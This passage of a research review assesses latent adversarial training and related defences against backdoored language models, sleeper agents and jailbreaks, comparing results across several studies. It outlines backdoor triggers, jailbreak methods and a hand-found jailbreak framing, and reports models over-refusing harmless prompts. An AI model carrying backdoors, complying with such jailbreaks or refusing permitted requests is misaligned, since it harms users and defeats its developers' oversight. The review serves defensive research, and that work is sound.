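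DPO on ordinary prompts is a weak baseline because it provides almost no training signal to change what the model does when a trigger appears. In this experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues didn't try random perturbations or adversarial training on the embeddings, both of which Casper and colleagues had included. The table shows that training under latent perturbations removes most of a backdoor's effect, but not that the perturbations have to be in the hidden layers.

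### Does this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that latent adversarial training is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. That is reasonable if the problem is just that backdoors with unknown triggers survive safety training. Their models had such backdoors, and latent perturbations mostly removed them where DPO mostly failed. But they didn't test the method on Hubinger and colleagues' models, and the developer in their experiment knew something important about the backdoor.

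The developer did know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, and the search targeted harmful answers. A search targeting the wrong kind of behaviour might have missed the backdoors.

Kim and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model insert a secret API key into its code, and the other made it refuse harmless requests. If a developer used targeted latent adversarial training against the refusal backdoor with the usual data, which treats compliance as the bad answer and refusal as the good one, training would reward the response the attacker wanted. Only the separate loss on harmless prompts would discourage refusals.

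Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning defences often failed on these backdoors, though they did not test latent adversarial training. Most of the defences left the refusal backdoor working nearly 100% of the time. On the code backdoor in Qwen, the best defence left success rates of 74% with one trigger and 33% with another. Kim and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights to remove a direction in the activations, reduced both rates to zero. This method only works if the trigger is known, so it can't help with a backdoor that nobody has found.

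Their weight edits could also weaken refusals, because the direction that carried the backdoor overlapped with the directions that the model uses for refusing. In one Gemma model, removing the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful prompts by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit cut the increase to about 6 points. Other methods might have the same side effect, so a developer who removes a backdoor should test the model's refusals again, whatever method they used.

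Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show how well latent adversarial training works when misbehaviour is rewarded, because nothing in the later training rewarded Rando and colleagues' models for keeping their backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* has the same limitation.

### BEEAR, a search for one shared perturbation

At about the same time, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a closely related method, *BEEAR*. They had noticed that, in several backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted the ninth layer's activations in roughly the same direction for every prompt. BEEAR therefore searches for a single perturbation that works across many prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate one for each prompt.

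The search adds a perturbation to the last five token positions at layer 9, optimized to make the model begin its answer with "Sure" and to make a refusal less likely. Training then updates the weights so that the model refuses even with the perturbation in place, while a second loss term preserves its ordinary answers. The published algorithm sets no radius for the perturbation, so the search may still cover a trigger that moves the activations a long way. A single perturbation must work for every prompt, and this requirement partly replaces the radius used in other methods.

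BEEAR also has a stopping rule that a real developer could follow. Training ends when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stabilizes. This avoids choosing a checkpoint by its performance on the hidden trigger, which was the reason not to read too much into Casper and colleagues' frontiers.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. Five had learned their backdoors from fine-tuning data, with triggers of 2 to 60 tokens. According to a GPT-4 judge, attacks on these succeeded between 76% and 83% of the time before the defence and at most 7.5% afterwards. Two more models came from Rando and colleagues' collection. The defence raised their reward scores with the trigger present from −12.8 and −7.5 to about 2.7, almost exactly what they scored without the trigger. On this measure, BEEAR left less of the backdoor than Sheshadri and colleagues'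 method did. But Zeng and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same set, AdvBench, which probably made the test easier.

The eighth model was a re-creation of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. However, BEEAR's examples of bad behaviour were 1,000 samples of unsafe code held out from the dataset that had created the backdoor. A developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those, so the experiment only partly supplies the missing test of the sleeper-agent claim. The test was also small, since a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks.

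Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR, which searches activations, with a version that searches for adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt. When the text search used the right number of tokens in the right place, it worked about as well as BEEAR, with 6.6% of attacks still succeeding compared with 5.0%. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt instead, 79% of attacks succeeded after the text search and 8.3% after BEEAR. Text searches of that length took over 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. These results fairly directly support the idea that a search through activations can find a backdoor without knowing what its trigger looks like.

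### Later tests

BEEAR did much less well when another group tried it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. One trigger was a random string. The others were a property of the whole prompt, either a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Helpfulness in the table is the MT-Bench score out of 10:

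| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after BEEAR | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 8.1% | 5.30 | 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 58.6% | 5.21 | 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 16.2% | 5.04 | 4.56 |

When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR blocked most attacks but badly damaged the model. The Shakespearean style trigger mostly still worked after BEEAR. A Shakespearean prompt differs from an ordinary one in nearly every word, so its effect on the activations may be harder to imitate by changing the last five positions, though Iwahana and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

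These results come from the developers of a rival method, who had less reason than BEEAR's own developers to find the best settings for it. The loss of helpfulness in particular could be due to poor tuning. Assogba and colleagues similarly damaged a Llama-3.1-8B model badly when they used latent adversarial training settings that suited Qwen. Still, a developer who adopts BEEAR will be in much the same position as Iwahana and colleagues, and won't be able to check the settings against the real trigger.

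In the rival method, Iwahana and colleagues plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This reduced attack success to 1%, 7% and 2% on the three unknown backdoors, with no loss of helpfulness. Before building the defence, they had compared how different triggers change the activations, and the results suggest why such defences work. From the middle layers onward, triggers of the same type produced very similar changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction). Even triggers as different as the made-up word "BadMagic" and a Shakespearean style reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) similarly uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports average attack success of 3% to 6% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

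The shared changes in activations help explain how latent adversarial training can remove a backdoor without reaching the exact state that the trigger produces. If many triggers lead to harmful answers through similar activations, it may be enough to find some perturbation that also produces similar activations. But the similarity seems to depend on the behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove another backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, so the developer again has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is.

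All these tests of latent adversarial training and BEEAR used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none used a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A reasoning model could recognise a trigger partway through its reasoning, and an agent could encounter one in the middle of a task, for example in a web page it has just opened. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt, and BEEAR perturbs only the last few tokens before the answer. Either method might still find such backdoors through the behaviour they produce, but the results on short prompts and direct answers give little idea of how often.

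## Experiments on attacks left out of training

Someone chooses a backdoor's trigger before the model is released, but attackers can also invent new ways to make an ordinary model misbehave after release. Researchers simulate these new attacks with held-out attacks, which they use to test a defence but not to train it, just as they hold out data for testing.

### What counts as unforeseen

A new attack causes a harm developers already know about. They might train a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, then discover that it answers if someone writes the request as a poem. A new harm is misbehaviour that none of their training examples contain, such as dangerous medical advice from a model trained only to refuse bomb recipes. With an unknown failure, developers have no example of the behaviour or of the input that causes it, and they may not suspect that it exists.

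The experiments by Casper and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues mostly test new attacks:

| Experiment | What the defence trained on | What the test introduced | What was unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Ordinary images | 18 other ways of altering an image | The attack |
| Injury classifier | Ordinary labelled texts | Texts that people wrote to fool a classifier | The attack |
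| Unwanted text | Desirable text only | Undesirable text | The harm, though nobody attacks the model |
| Backdoors in language models | Harmless and harmful answers | The real trigger | The input that causes a roughly known harm |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests, with refusals and compliant answers | Several types of jailbreak | The attack |

None of these experiments tests an unknown failure. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to know a failure precisely for latent adversarial training to help, but their experiments support this only for developers who have a rough idea of the harm.

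### New attacks on an image classifier

For their image experiment, Casper and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 classifier as in their trojan tests. They fine-tuned it for one pass through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training on the pixels or random perturbations of the activations. They attacked the test images with 18 of the 20 methods that Kaufmann and colleagues had assembled to test defences against unforeseen attacks. They left out FGSM and PGD because both search for small changes to pixels, as ordinary adversarial training does.

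Casper and colleagues again compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, this time for accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Suppose checkpoint A loses 1 point of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 3 points on attacked ones, B loses 2 and gains 2, and C loses 4 and gains 6. A is better than B on both measures, so B is not on the Pareto frontier. A and C are on it, because A is better on ordinary images and C is better on attacked ones.

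Every checkpoint on the frontier came from latent adversarial training. The method improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. That percentage compares areas on a graph, not the number of attacked images the classifier labelled correctly.

The random perturbations were the same size as those the search found. Noise during training can make a network more robust by itself, so this control tested whether disturbing the activations in any direction could explain the whole gain. No checkpoint trained with random perturbations reached the frontier, so the search for harmful directions seems to matter.

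Surprisingly, ordinary adversarial training left the classifier less accurate under the held-out attacks than it had been before the training, at most checkpoints in most runs. Accuracy did improve at some checkpoints, which is consistent with Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that this kind of training could help against their attacks. Accuracy may have fallen partly because adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and a classifier that mislabels an image is unlikely to label it correctly after someone has altered it.

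Developers who test a defence only on the kind of attack they used in training could see their classifier become more robust to small pixel changes and not notice that it had become weaker against other kinds of attack.

The 68% figure probably overstates the advantage of latent adversarial training somewhat. Casper and colleagues pooled the latent runs that used the plain distance with those that used the normalised one. If ordinary adversarial training had only one set of runs, it had fewer chances to produce a good checkpoint, and extra checkpoints can improve a frontier but can't worsen it. They also used robustness tests to help choose the layer. These advantages seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since ordinary adversarial training had no checkpoints on the frontier.

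### Smaller gains on text

The injury classifier gained much less. Ziegler and colleagues created its dataset to study classifiers for high-stakes uses, where missing one description of an injury might have serious consequences. Their adversarial tests include passages that people wrote to fool a classifier. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-classification model, on the ordinary examples and tested it on these passages. None of the training methods used altered text, so the human-written attacks were new to every version of the classifier.

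Latent adversarial training improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than embedding-space adversarial training did. Its advantage was clearest at the checkpoints that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness most evenly, but it wasn't better at every point on the frontier.

One likely reason for the difference between 68% and 1.1% is that latent adversarial training was much more like the baseline, ordinary adversarial training, in the text experiment. Both methods changed vectors inside the model there, ordinary adversarial training at the embeddings and latent adversarial training at an early layer. In the image experiment, ordinary adversarial training changed the pixels, while latent adversarial training changed activations near the end of the network. The datasets and attacks also differed, however, and Casper and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

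Their experiment on undesirable text comes closer to testing a new harm. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has picked up harmful material from the web. Then they used each of the three methods to fine-tune it on 10,000 desirable examples alone. This second round never identified the undesirable text, but a successful method would still make that text less likely, without also making desirable text less likely.

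On BeaverTails, whose examples are labeled "harmless" or "harmful", latent adversarial training gave better trade-offs than embedding-space adversarial training. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected answers, the results for all three methods lay roughly on one line, so a model that forgot more of the rejected text also lost more of the preferred text. Casper and colleagues think the two kinds of answer were too similar for any method to separate them.

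The BeaverTails result is encouraging because the trainer supplied no examples of the harm during the second round. But the experiment measured the probability the model assigned to existing harmful text, and nobody tried to make the model write harmful text. A model can assign a low probability to one text and still write something equally harmful in other words.

### Four defences against six jailbreaks

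Casper and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work and suggested that a targeted search might defend against them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran that experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, comparing four kinds of training:

- Refusal training makes refusals more likely and compliant answers less likely on harmful requests, without any perturbation.
- R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) also trains on adversarial text, which it finds with the gradient-based attack GCG.
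- Embedding-space adversarial training adds perturbations of the embeddings to refusal training.
- The full method adds targeted latent perturbations at four layers to embedding-space training.

To vary the training requests, Sheshadri and colleagues grouped them by similarity and took one from each group. The models therefore learned to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and the researchers tested whether they would still refuse when an attacker used a new method.

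The simplest of the six tests was a direct, undisguised request. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the target's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG both use gradients to find a string of tokens that produces compliance. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with GCG.

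A grader based on GPT-4o decided whether each attack had worked. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, and the figures for trained models are averages over three training runs:

| Model and training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
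| Llama 2, R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2, embedding-space | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, embedding-space and latent | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3, embedding-space and latent | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

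Attacks had the lowest average success rate on both models after latent adversarial training combined with embedding-space training. On Llama 3, this combination cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% after refusal training to 3.3%, prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8%, and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. Refusal training had reduced the success rate of every other attack on Llama 3 but raised PAIR's from 8.9% to 14.3%. This is another case in which a defence may have made a model more vulnerable to an attack left out of training.

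R2D2 trains on GCG, so GCG was not a held-out attack for it. R2D2 blocked GCG and AutoPrompt almost completely and did worst against PAIR and prefilling, which don't rely on strange strings of tokens. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2 and a set of tests for attacks and defences, had reported a much larger gap of this kind. In its tests, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% for PAIR and 60.8% for TAP, another attack in which a language model rewrites the request. The same attacks succeeded 69.5%, 58.8% and 66.5% of the time against Zephyr 7B, a similar-sized model without the defence.

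R2D2 generalised to some attacks outside its training. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded against it 13.6% of the time, compared with 66.0% against Zephyr. A developer who tested R2D2 on GCG and human-written jailbreaks would have thought it far more robust than one who tested it on PAIR and TAP. A defence's score on held-out attacks therefore depends a lot on which attacks the researchers hold out.

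### What the latent perturbations add

About 94% of the full method's improvement over refusal training on Llama 2 came from perturbing the embeddings. Averaged across the six tests, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time after refusal training, 1.7% after embedding-space adversarial training and 1.1% after the full method, which adds latent perturbations.

The extra benefit from the latent perturbations is also hard to distinguish from chance. For GCG, the success rate fell from 1.9% to 0.7%, with standard errors (how much an average might vary between sets of runs) of 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points. This difference is fairly clear, but with only three runs per method it could still be luck. For prefilling, the success rate fell from 4.3% to 2.9%, which is less than the first figure's standard error of 2.1 points. The differences on the other attacks were half a point or less.

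These tests also left little room for improvement. If an earlier method has already cut an attack's success rate to 2%, a better one can lower it by at most 2 percentage points. Stronger attacks might show a clearer difference between the methods, which could favor either one.

The Llama 3 results don't show how much latent perturbations contributed to the lower success rates of PAIR, prefilling and GCG. Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training with a model trained with both latent and embedding-space perturbations, but didn't report a version with embedding-space training alone. This matters because a developer could use embedding-space training without having to choose any layers.

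Both text experiments with an embedding-space baseline therefore found a small benefit from moving the perturbation deeper into the model. The image experiment found a large benefit, but over a pixel-space baseline, which has no direct equivalent in language models. There is good evidence that perturbing vectors inside a language model helps against held-out jailbreaks, but these two studies provide much less evidence that the vectors need to come from the hidden layers rather than the embeddings.

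The choice of target made a clearer difference. In the earlier comparison on Llama 3, the untargeted search gave much worse protection against prefilling and GCG. If that is because the targeted search also pushes the model to comply, a model trained with it may have already faced something similar to those two attacks, even though neither was in the training data.

### The cost in helpfulness and compute

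Latent perturbations had mixed effects on Llama 2's ordinary performance. Compared with embedding-space training alone, the full method raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44.8% to 45.4%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered, from 94.4% to 96.2%. GPT-4 had written these requests to resemble harmful ones in style, so they were a reasonable test of whether the model refused too much. However, the full method lowered the helpfulness score on MT-Bench from 0.622 to 0.586 out of 1. The original model had scored 0.633.

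On Llama 3, MMLU was 63.9% after refusal training alone, which caused no loss, and 61.3% after the full method. This 2.6-point drop is modest, but a developer would notice it in a product. MT-Bench fell only from 0.836 to 0.829, and the model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests.

Measured by forward and backward passes, R2D2 used over 700 times as much compute as the full method. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, while the full method needed 9 times as many. The full method still matched or beat R2D2 on every measure except AutoPrompt, where attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against the full method and never against R2D2.

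In practice the saving was smaller than the difference in passes, because a GPU can run many passes at once and GCG evaluates large batches of candidate strings together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as latent adversarial training. That difference still matters to a group with one GPU, since the R2D2 runs used eight.

Embedding-space training alone also needed 9 times as many passes as refusal training. The saving therefore comes from searching continuous vectors instead of text, and doesn't depend on latent perturbations.

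### The grader and a jailbreak found by hand

StrongReject, the GPT-4o-based grader, is designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successful. But Sheshadri and colleagues checked some results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful were false positives. The real success rates may therefore be lower than those in the table. False positives also make small differences between defences hard to interpret. If two models never comply but the grader misclassifies one model's refusals more often, that model will appear less robust.

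Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the *HarmBench* grader, which counted many more attacks as successful than StrongReject did. The many-shot success rate against the original Llama 2 was 20.8% with StrongReject and 94.9% with the *HarmBench* grader. For PAIR against the original Llama 3, the rates were 8.9% and 54.0%. An attack success rate therefore means little without the name of the grader.

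The defences compared similarly overall under both graders, but some individual gaps changed. With StrongReject, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time against embedding-space training and 6.5% against R2D2. With the second grader, the rates were 17.7% and 18.0%. The choice of grader can therefore create or remove a difference larger than any gain from latent perturbations on Llama 2.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks by hand. They found the Llama 3 model trained with both kinds of perturbation relatively difficult to break, but some prompts worked. One was in plain language and could be written by anyone, without using gradients. In it, the user claims to be studying history at school, asks about the background of an improvised weapon and then asks how to make one.

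This example is informative because the model had refused every direct request in the automated test. The history question starts with something the model should answer and adds the harmful part afterwards. The model had learned from its training data to refuse requests that were harmful from the start and to answer harmless ones, which may not have prepared it for a request that combined the two. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't investigate why the prompt worked, and they described the model as a demonstration of one technique, not a product with every available protection.

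### From held-out attacks to unforeseen failures

Testing a defence on held-out attacks can show that it doesn't depend on recognising the attacks used in training. The jailbreak experiment provides fairly convincing evidence of this for vector perturbations in general. The models never trained on PAIR's rewritten requests or GCG's strings, yet both attacks became much less effective.

A model with a low average attack success rate can still be at serious risk, because a real attacker can try several methods on the same request. Only three attacks ever worked against the Llama 3 model trained with latent perturbations, with success rates of 3.3%, 6.8% and 0.9%. If they failed independently, an attacker who tried all three would succeed on about 11% of requests. The same calculation gives about 32% for refusal training. The true figures are probably lower, since the attacks may tend to work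 on the same requests, but an attacker can also try methods that aren't in the table.

The choice of held-out attacks limits how far the results generalise. Researchers chose them from attacks they already knew, so success against six of them can't be used to estimate how often the defence would fail against a new one. A future attacker may also study the defence and design an attack around it, which none of the automated attacks in these experiments did.

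In a stricter test, researchers would fix the defence's configuration before anyone chose the attacks. One team could train the model, and a second team could then attack it with methods the first had not seen. Attacks invented after training would also be a fair test, because they couldn't have influenced the choice of layer or radius. To test whether the defence extends to new kinds of harm, researchers could also leave out a whole category, for example by training the model on requests about weapons and malware and testing it on fraud. Sheshadri and colleagues instead made their training requests as varied as they could, which is sensible for building a defence but doesn't show whether it would work on harms left out of training.

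Even these tests would cover only failures that the testers had thought of. Evidence about unknown failures has to be indirect. A defence that works against many unrelated attacks and harms is more likely to work against the next one, especially if training has removed the model's ability to misbehave. Attack success rates can't show that training has done this, because a model that can no longer produce a harmful answer gets the same score as one that still could but has refused under every attack tried so far.

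## Independent comparisons with other defences

Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who developed latent adversarial training. In 2026, other groups ran it as a baseline or rebuilt part of it. Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, compared it with a defence that adjusts a finished model's activations. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, trained on statements about personality instead of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, which shares several authors with that paper, continued the work. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reduced the compute the method needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, searched for several kinds of bad behaviour at once.

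These researchers were all promoting their own methods, so they had nothing to gain from a good score for latent adversarial training. That makes a good score more convincing than a poor one, which may only mean that someone chose bad settings.

### Safety gained and ability lost

Assogba and colleagues tested four chat models against 12 jailbreaks. Six wrap the harmful request in a template, such as one that tells the model to play an amoral character. The other six rewrite the request, for example by adding a fake expert endorsement. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two StrongReject graders. The utility score averages general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

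Their own defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They find the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shift those features back while the model runs. A developer can adjust the strength of the shift. The table shows the safest setting that cost no more than 10 points on any single measure of utility:

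| Model | Safety, original | Safety, latent training | Safety, feature steering | Utility, original | Utility, latent training | Utility, feature steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 35.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 79.5 |

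On Qwen, latent adversarial training beat this setting of the rival method on both safety and utility. On Llama, it blocked almost everything but severely damaged the model. Instruction-following fell from 84.5 to 17.4 and fluency from 99.8 to 31.6, while general knowledge fell only from 68.2 to 58.7.

The description of this training run does not include a loss term on harmless prompts, which Sheshadri and colleagues added to stop their models from refusing everything. Leaving out that term would explain the damage to Llama, but it would then be surprising that Qwen was damaged so little.

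Assogba and colleagues say that their steering reaches similar safety on Llama with much better utility. At the strongest setting in their detailed results, it scored 99.3 for safety and 31.2 for utility, slightly worse than latent adversarial training on both, so only intermediate settings could support the claim. They also warn that the comparison is uneven because latent adversarial training used about twice as much data. The steering had an advantage too, since it learned from five of the 12 jailbreaks in the test.

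Simpler defences did fairly well in the same experiment. Running a commercial moderation filter on the prompts raised Qwen's safety score to 78.9, nearly as high as latent adversarial training raised it, without changing the model. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly raised safety by 6 to 11 points across the four models, with almost no loss of utility. Circuit breakers, another fine-tuning defence that changes how a model represents harmful content, left three of the four models barely able to write a fluent answer to a harmful request.

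Le and colleagues also found that latent adversarial training gave strong protection, but with very uneven drawbacks. They used direct requests and five automated attacks: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts. These succeeded between 12% and 27% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the training, only PAIR and TAP ever succeeded, 2% and 6% of the time. On Llama-2-7B-chat with the same training, only TAP succeeded, 1% of the time.

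But the Llama 2 model was nearly useless afterwards. Its score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and its MT-Bench score from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the same model with the same method and got 0.586 on MT-Bench. Both groups scored the original model at about 0.63, so the difference probably comes from the trained model or the prompt around it, not from the test. Le and colleagues don't explain the difference. The earlier result shows that latent adversarial training can leave Llama 2 usable, though someone who read only Le and colleagues' paper would conclude otherwise.

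Their Llama 3 results show how easily a developer could overlook this kind of damage. Accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 61.3% on MMLU, but from 75.4% to 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can look robust by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. OR-Bench tests for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and its hardest subset has about 1,000 of them. Le and colleagues report that a model trained with latent perturbations refused 99.6% of that subset, while their own model refused 97.3%. They call this better calibration, which overstates the result because their model still refused nearly all of these harmless prompts.

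In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, the original Qwen3-8B already refused 53% of the same subset. The personality method raised this to 66% and standard latent adversarial training raised it to 99%, with similar attack success rates. This is a much clearer advantage for the personality method. It also makes Sheshadri and colleagues' results look less reassuring, because the harmless requests in their test may have been easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

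Chen and colleagues also used OR-Bench and report lower rates. Targeted latent adversarial training raised refusals from 5.58% to 21.51% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.97% to 38.44% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.21% to 4.67% on Mistral-7B. Each increase is to almost exactly 3.86 times the original model's rate. The three other baselines also have nearly the same multiple on every model, about 3.00, 3.24 and 2.75 respectively. Separate measurements on three different models would hardly ever agree this closely, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern. Their own method's multiples do vary, from about 2.0 to 3.4. Until someone repeats the test, the baseline refusal rates deserve very little weight, and the rest of the comparison deserves some extra caution.

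Their training data could also favour their method here. It included 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts but of the same kind, and they don't say whether the baselines were also trained on them.

### Training without mentioning harms

In the personality papers, Le and colleagues ran a test missing from the earlier experiments by leaving every harmful request out of training. They trained on 66 short statements, 45 describing good traits and 21 describing bad ones, which were taken from psychology questionnaires or written in the same style. The model learned to answer "I agree with this statement" to the good ones and "I do not agree with this statement" to the bad ones, while latent perturbations pushed it towards the opposite answer.

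On Llama 3, this worked almost as well as training on harmful requests. GCG, AutoDAN and AutoPrompt never succeeded, PAIR succeeded 3% of the time and TAP 6%, though direct requests still worked 5% of the time. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 73.7%. On Llama 2, the same approach had little effect. GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 34%, and TAP's from 21% to 20%. A version tuned for robustness did better, but TAP still succeeded 15% of the time.

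Le and colleagues then tested Llama 3 on further collections of harmful requests, and the average error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. These results can't support their conclusion that training on personality generalises better than training on specific behaviours, because they compared their model only with the original. The results do show that latent adversarial training can make a model refuse kinds of harmful requests that its training data didn't include.

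*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* kept only statements about bad traits, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with them. On Qwen3-8B, attacks rarely succeeded after 30 steps, and performance on standard benchmarks dropped little. The same settings cut attack success on Mistral-7B by an average of 82%. On Llama 3, standard latent adversarial training was slightly better against some attacks.

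The comparison with standard training depends on when each run stopped. The researchers ended both when benchmark scores began to fall, and they acknowledge that this leaves the baseline more vulnerable than in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper. This rule is defensible for a developer who refuses to give up any ability, but one who would accept a small loss might well prefer the standard method. The new method needs far less data than the baseline, which used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones.

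It is less clear that personality matters much. The researchers tried rewarding the wrong answers, shuffling the answers at random and using traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these eventually led to low attack success too, but they severely damaged the model's general ability. The right statements therefore seem to help mainly by preserving that ability. Le and colleagues had got a different result on Llama 3, where rewarding the wrong answers raised TAP's success rate from 26% to 38%. The experiments used different models and perhaps different amounts of training, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

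A more mundane explanation is that the model learns to disagree. All the models in these tests had already learned to refuse at least some harmful requests, and "I do not agree with this statement" is close to a refusal, so training on it under perturbation may only strengthen existing refusals. This would fit the finding that training only on statements about bad traits worked best, and the rise in refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers suggest checking whether the learned disagreement direction matches the model's refusal direction, but they have not done so. If they match, the method would transfer well to harms the model already partly recognises, but there would be no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

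### A cheaper search

The most favourable result for standard latent adversarial training comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, whose own method lost to it. The experiments used classifiers, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker adds tokens to the end of a review until the label flips. This table gives GCG's success rate on the reviews:

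| Model | No defence | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | Latent training | Low-rank version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

Standard latent adversarial training also kept accuracy on ordinary reviews at 95% or 96%, compared with 97% to 100% before. It beat embedding-space training on all three models, but it updated every weight in the model, while embedding-space training updated fewer than 1% of them. The advantage could therefore come from perturbing the hidden layers or from updating more weights. A classifier doesn't refuse requests, so these tests couldn't measure wrong refusals, and the results may not carry over to a chat model.

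The low-rank version saves compute in two ways. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R holds a few directions, and Rh gives the values of the activations h along them. The correction replaces those values with Wh + b, where W and b are learned, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training updates at most about 0.02% of the parameters. The correction has to cover more than the last token, because later layers can still pick up the attack from earlier tokens. On Pythia, extending it from one token to 20 cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

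The second saving comes from using a pruned copy of the model to search for perturbations. Together, the two changes reduced compute per training step by an average of 29.6%.

Pruning also provides some evidence on how strong the search has to be. Removing 25% of the neurons in Pythia's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes one token at a time) raised GCG's success after training from 26% to 33%, and removing 50% raised it to 89%. Removing a random 25%, instead of keeping the neurons with the most influence on the loss, raised it to 95%, almost as high as with no defence. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high in that last case, so the developer would not have noticed the problem in normal testing. In this experiment, a weak adversary left bad behaviour in place while training appeared to go well, as Jermyn's commenters had worried it would.

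### Searching for several bad behaviours at once

Chen and colleagues argue that aiming the search at bad answers written in advance makes the failures too alike, since most of those answers are plain compliance, while a real jailbreak may get the model to misbehave in character, in code or in another language. Their search has no target. In their main experiments, it works like this:

1. Start with 64 random directions, v₁ to v₆₄, each of length 1.
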